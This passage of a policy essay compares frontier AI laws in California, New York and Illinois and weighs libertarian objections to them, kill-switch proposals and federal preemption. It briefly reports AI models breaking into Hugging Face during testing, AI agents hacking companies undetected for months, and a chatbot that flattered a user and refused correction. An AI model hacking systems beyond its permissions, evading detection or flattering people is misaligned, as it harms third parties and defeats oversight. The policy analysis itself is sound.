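The chatbot law's supporters have a serious case as well. The law also prohibits chatbots from encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. Those who welcomed it included the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide after what the article calls a dangerous relationship with a chatbot. But Nolan Brown seems right that flattery and companionship are hard to define, and that age checks will burden adults too. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reported that the unit will start enforcing these rules in June 2027.

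None of this is an argument against the RAISE Act, which does not regulate what a chatbot may say to its users. Nolan Brown described the act neutrally, as requiring advanced developers to register and promptly report security issues. She also accepted that pursuing scammers and hackers who use AI is normal police work.

### The follow-up bill

She was more critical of S10731, a proposed follow-up known as the RAISE Act 2.0, writing that it "even more closely ties AI model development to state approval and control". That is a reasonable description of the new bill, but "even more" is unfair to the current law, under which developers need no approval.

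Gounardes had been trying for months to restore provisions removed when the RAISE Act was rewritten. In May 2026 he introduced a bill to have the state set minimum standards against "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (LegiList's summary, *S 10456*) and another on outside verification of compliance (New York State Senate, 2026). According to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Hochul said in September that the state could require a kill switch, the feature Reason's columnist had mocked in SB 1047.

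S10731, which Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October, goes further than any of these. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, even if they had no product to sell yet. They would have to report quarterly how much of their AI research they had automated, and let state-licensed examiners check their safety practices. DIGIT could limit the computing power they used for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York.

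Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, BKReader reported. A first violation that lasted 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under the current law. In early November the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners were among the most important provisions. Regulators now depend largely on what companies disclose and on employees who risk their careers by speaking up. Snyder said the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack had only a few days and limited access to company information. This is a strong argument for independent examiners, but it does not show that the state should also control computing power.

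The Foundation's 2025 complaint fits that power much better than it fit the original bill. The attorney general would still need a court's permission to restrict a release, but an executive office would decide when a company had to train with less.

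## Whether one state's AI law governs the country and leads to stricter ones

Reason's most persistent objection to state AI laws is that a rule made in California, or sometimes New York, ends up governing the whole country. A developer normally trains a model once and then offers it everywhere, so a New York limit on training would affect users in Texas too.

### The California effect

Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* made the argument in 2024, before Newsom decided on SB 1047. The title plays on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European Union rules to become global ones. The Sacramento effect is more commonly called the California effect, a term the political scientist David Vogel used in the 1990s for the spread of strict standards such as California's limits on car exhaust.

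The argument starts from the claim that AI developers cannot leave California, because the market is too large to give up and many of them are based there. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. The 2024 article contrasted large language models with self-driving cars, which a company can keep out of a state whose rules it dislikes. A developer could offer Californians a separate version of its model, but it would have to build and test two products and identify which users were in California. Most companies would rather follow the stricter rule everywhere, as they did, according to the article, after California adopted its data privacy rules in 2018. California's rule then becomes the national one without a vote in Congress.

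Jack Nicastro made the same case in Reason in September 2025, mostly by citing outside experts. Rinehart told him that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the de facto national standard. Chilson compared state laws to laboratory experiments and said, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". He said a California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, for example, forced national companies to re-engineer their products.

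A year later, Josh Pauzé applied the argument to Newsom's latest plans in *California Wants to Write America's AI Rules*, published in Reason on 22 September 2026. The governor's office had called California's AI framework a "guidebook for the nation", but Thierer told Pauzé it was "a rule book".

The argument works well for rules that change the model itself. If California banned the release of a model, or made its developer retrain it, people in Texas would lose that model too. But SB 53 mostly makes companies write documents. Developer A from the earlier example can publish one safety framework and sell the same model in every state. Texans may pay a tiny share of the cost of writing it, but the developer doesn't have to re-engineer anything for them. A company might delay a release nationwide to follow its safety framework, but the company would have written that requirement itself.

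Other states also benefit if California's rules prevent a cyberattack or an engineered disease, since neither would stop at the state line. Most of the people Reason quotes would agree that this spillover is a good reason to want a national law, but it is a weaker reason to want California to do nothing until Congress passes one.

### The Commerce Clause

If a state's law does govern the whole country, one might expect companies to challenge it in court. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders, but a law that treats both alike is vulnerable only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive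 compared with its local benefits.

The 2024 article expressed some hope for such challenges. Pauzé was more cautious, noting that the Supreme Court had narrowed the doctrine and that companies had been reluctant to sue. He linked to the ruling in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. California produces hardly any pork, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued, much as Reason's writers do about AI, that they could not practically separate the meat bound for California and would have to change how farms across the country operated.

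All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has effects like these in other states. The Court also rejected, by five votes to four, their claim that the law's burden outweighed its benefits, although the five justices disagreed about why.

SB 53 should be easier to defend than the pork law. It treats a developer in Seattle the same as one in San Francisco, and because so many AI companies are Californian, critics would struggle to accuse the state of pushing the cost onto outsiders. Publishing a safety plan is also a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. New York's law falls more heavily on companies from other states, but so did the pork law.

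Challengers would have to rely on the balancing test, which six of the nine justices in *Ross* were willing to keep for at least some even-handed laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made such a case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. They argued that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, imposed costs elsewhere that far outweighed their local benefits, and that inaction by Congress did not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. But a judge would have to weigh the cost of paperwork against a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, and three of the justices who upheld the pork law thought courts could not compare such different things.

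A state order to shut down a model for users everywhere would give challengers a much stronger case. So would New York's proposed limits on computing power, if the state applied them to data centers elsewhere.

### California, New York and Illinois

Reason's writers also complain of a patchwork of state laws, which is a different problem. If every company follows California's rules, each has one set to comply with instead of fifty. The 2024 article distinguishes the two outcomes, calling a patchwork perhaps the "best-case scenario" and a costly national standard set in Sacramento the more realistic one.

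In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. But most bills never pass, and these cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring. By late 2026 only three states had passed laws on frontier models. In an October 2026 comparison for AEI, John Bailey describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

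The third state is Illinois. Its Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) had broad support in the legislature, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. The governor signed it in July 2026. From 2028, large developers will need a yearly independent audit of their safety practices, a requirement that California and New York had considered and dropped.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
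|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| State duties that federal rules could replace | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, frameworks and audits |

Suppose Developer A discovers a critical safety incident at noon on 1 March 2027 that poses no immediate danger. It must report the incident to New York by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March, so reporting to both within three days meets both deadlines. In 2028 it will also need an auditor for Illinois, but it can show the same safety framework to the auditor and to the other two states. None of these duties conflicts with the others. The patchwork of laws adds some filing and one real expense, the audit.

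That could get worse, because officials in three states may read similar wording differently and New York's new office can add reporting duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, found broad agreement on safety frameworks, risk assessment and transparency, but less on definitions and on which developers a law should cover. CSIS warned that such details had often held up legislation.

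The comparison also fits poorly with the California effect. New York sets the shortest usual deadline and only Illinois requires audits, so a national company has to follow whichever state is strictest on each point. California has had more influence as a model for other legislatures. SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that a Republican in Michigan introduced a frontier AI bill in 2025. Those legislators were free to ignore California's law, and whether Illinois improved on it depends on one's view of audits.

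California, New York and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow a qualifying federal rule in place of the state's own. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. So Illinois, which has the heaviest requirements, is also the most willing to defer to federal rules. State officials would still decide which federal rules qualify, so these provisions fall well short of what Reason's writers want.

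### From published plans to a kill switch

Opponents of light AI laws also fear that they will lead to stricter ones. The Reason Foundation had warned that legislators might turn to stricter measures if transparency requirements failed, and California began to do so within a year of passing SB 53.

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for risk. If a developer hires one and someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Pauzé told his readers. Libertarians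 often recommend voluntary private certification as an alternative to regulation, so SB 813 is arguably closer to their ideas than SB 53.

Then came Newsom's executive order of 18 September. It told the Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November on four possible changes to state law:

- auditors stationed inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
- independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
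- a kill switch for frontier models, which an outside organization would keep testing
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that takes in loss of control

The order called for an assessment of whether these changes were technically feasible and likely to work, but did not impose any of them on developers. Still, the second and fourth items build directly on SB 53, and the third brings back a requirement from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

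The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California, they would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, in addition to the testing and shutdown powers. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the kill switch as several layers of intervention, not a single off button. The state would use it when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

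In early December, these were still only proposals for legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act on them quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, so one passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028. Moses points out that legislators could make it take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote.

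Writing before the recommendations came out, Pauzé thought Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 still held. He cited the governor's point that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and his 2024 remark that the state could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". He accepted that the background had "changed drastically" since then, but doubted that regulation would make anyone safer.

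The point about smaller models is still a good one, but it is an argument against the law's scope, so a state can answer it by regulating more companies. The November recommendations roughly do that by proposing baseline standards for all AI companies, which Pauzé presumably did not want.

Newsom's other objection in 2024, that SB 1047 did not account for where a system was used, has held up less well. OpenAI was still testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face, so a law that applied only to customers' use of a model would not have covered the incident.

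Supporters of stricter rules rely heavily on such incidents. Newsom's order cites apparent attempts to build biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot", Newsweek reported. Even Singer and colleagues, who want officials to gather evidence before writing detailed rules, wrote that risks once thought hypothetical had now been documented. The old complaint in Reason that the harms were theoretical no longer holds, but the incidents do not show that a state kill switch would work, particularly on copies of a model outside its developer's control.

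SB 53, the lighter law, does not seem to be the main cause of the stricter proposals. The kill switch came first, in SB 1047, and SB 53 was the compromise that left it out. CSIS wrote that the kill switch had "lost traction", since none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one. Its comparison ended in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face hack, and by November the governor of California was recommending a kill switch. The timing suggests that incidents such as the hack changed his mind and that SB 53 played little part.

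Libertarians who feared that SB 53 would lead to stricter laws were right that it made the next step easier. California already had a definition of a safety incident that it could widen, and it could not have asked auditors to check safety frameworks if companies had not been required to write them. But if the state had passed nothing in 2025, it would probably have faced the same incidents and had to choose between doing nothing and reviving SB 1047.

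### What Reason's writers would do instead

The 2024 article presented federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, as one way to stop California from setting national policy. In 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Nicastro reported that some people saw this as a win for federalism, but he gave nearly all his space to those who thought Congress had abandoned its responsibility for interstate commerce. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, told him that a "major AI breakthrough or accident" might create the pressure Congress needed to act. An accident did happen in July 2026, and California responded to it before Congress did.

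In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to CSIS, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. If it relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, it faces the same difficulty with *Ross* as a company would. Congress could override state laws much more simply, by passing a law of its own.

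But Reason's writers don't want the federal government to regulate AI as California does. In June 2026, Nick Gillespie attacked federal controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in a Reason piece titled *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* Twelve days earlier, the federal government had barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Gillespie recalled Mark Zuckerberg admitting in 2018 that big companies like Facebook could cope with new rules more easily than small ones, and he thought consumers would lose out.

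Writing in Reason in September 2026, Steven Greenhut doubted that any government could meaningfully control AI, since officials struggle to fix the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles and even the creators of AI systems don't understand them. He expected new rules to bring lawsuits and red tape and to protect big companies from start-ups. He acknowledged some worries about AI, describing a chatbot that flattered him and then refused to correct a mistake about a book, even after he mentioned that he had written it. His argument about government incompetence applies better to a shutdown order than to SB 53, which leaves the technical judgments to the companies.

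Reason has also suggested voluntary restraint. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for international coordination in September 2026, the magazine responded with *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026). The suggestion is a fair test of sincerity, since no law forces a company to build a model it thinks is dangerous. It is less convincing as a policy, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. Anthropic had wanted a law that also bound its rivals for this reason.

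Other libertarians would accept a federal law in exchange for an end to the state ones. Londono (2026) wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. A Republican and a Democrat in the House had released a draft of such a law in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Newsom wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The draft would end the California effect, at least for three years, but developers would still have duties much like those in SB 53.
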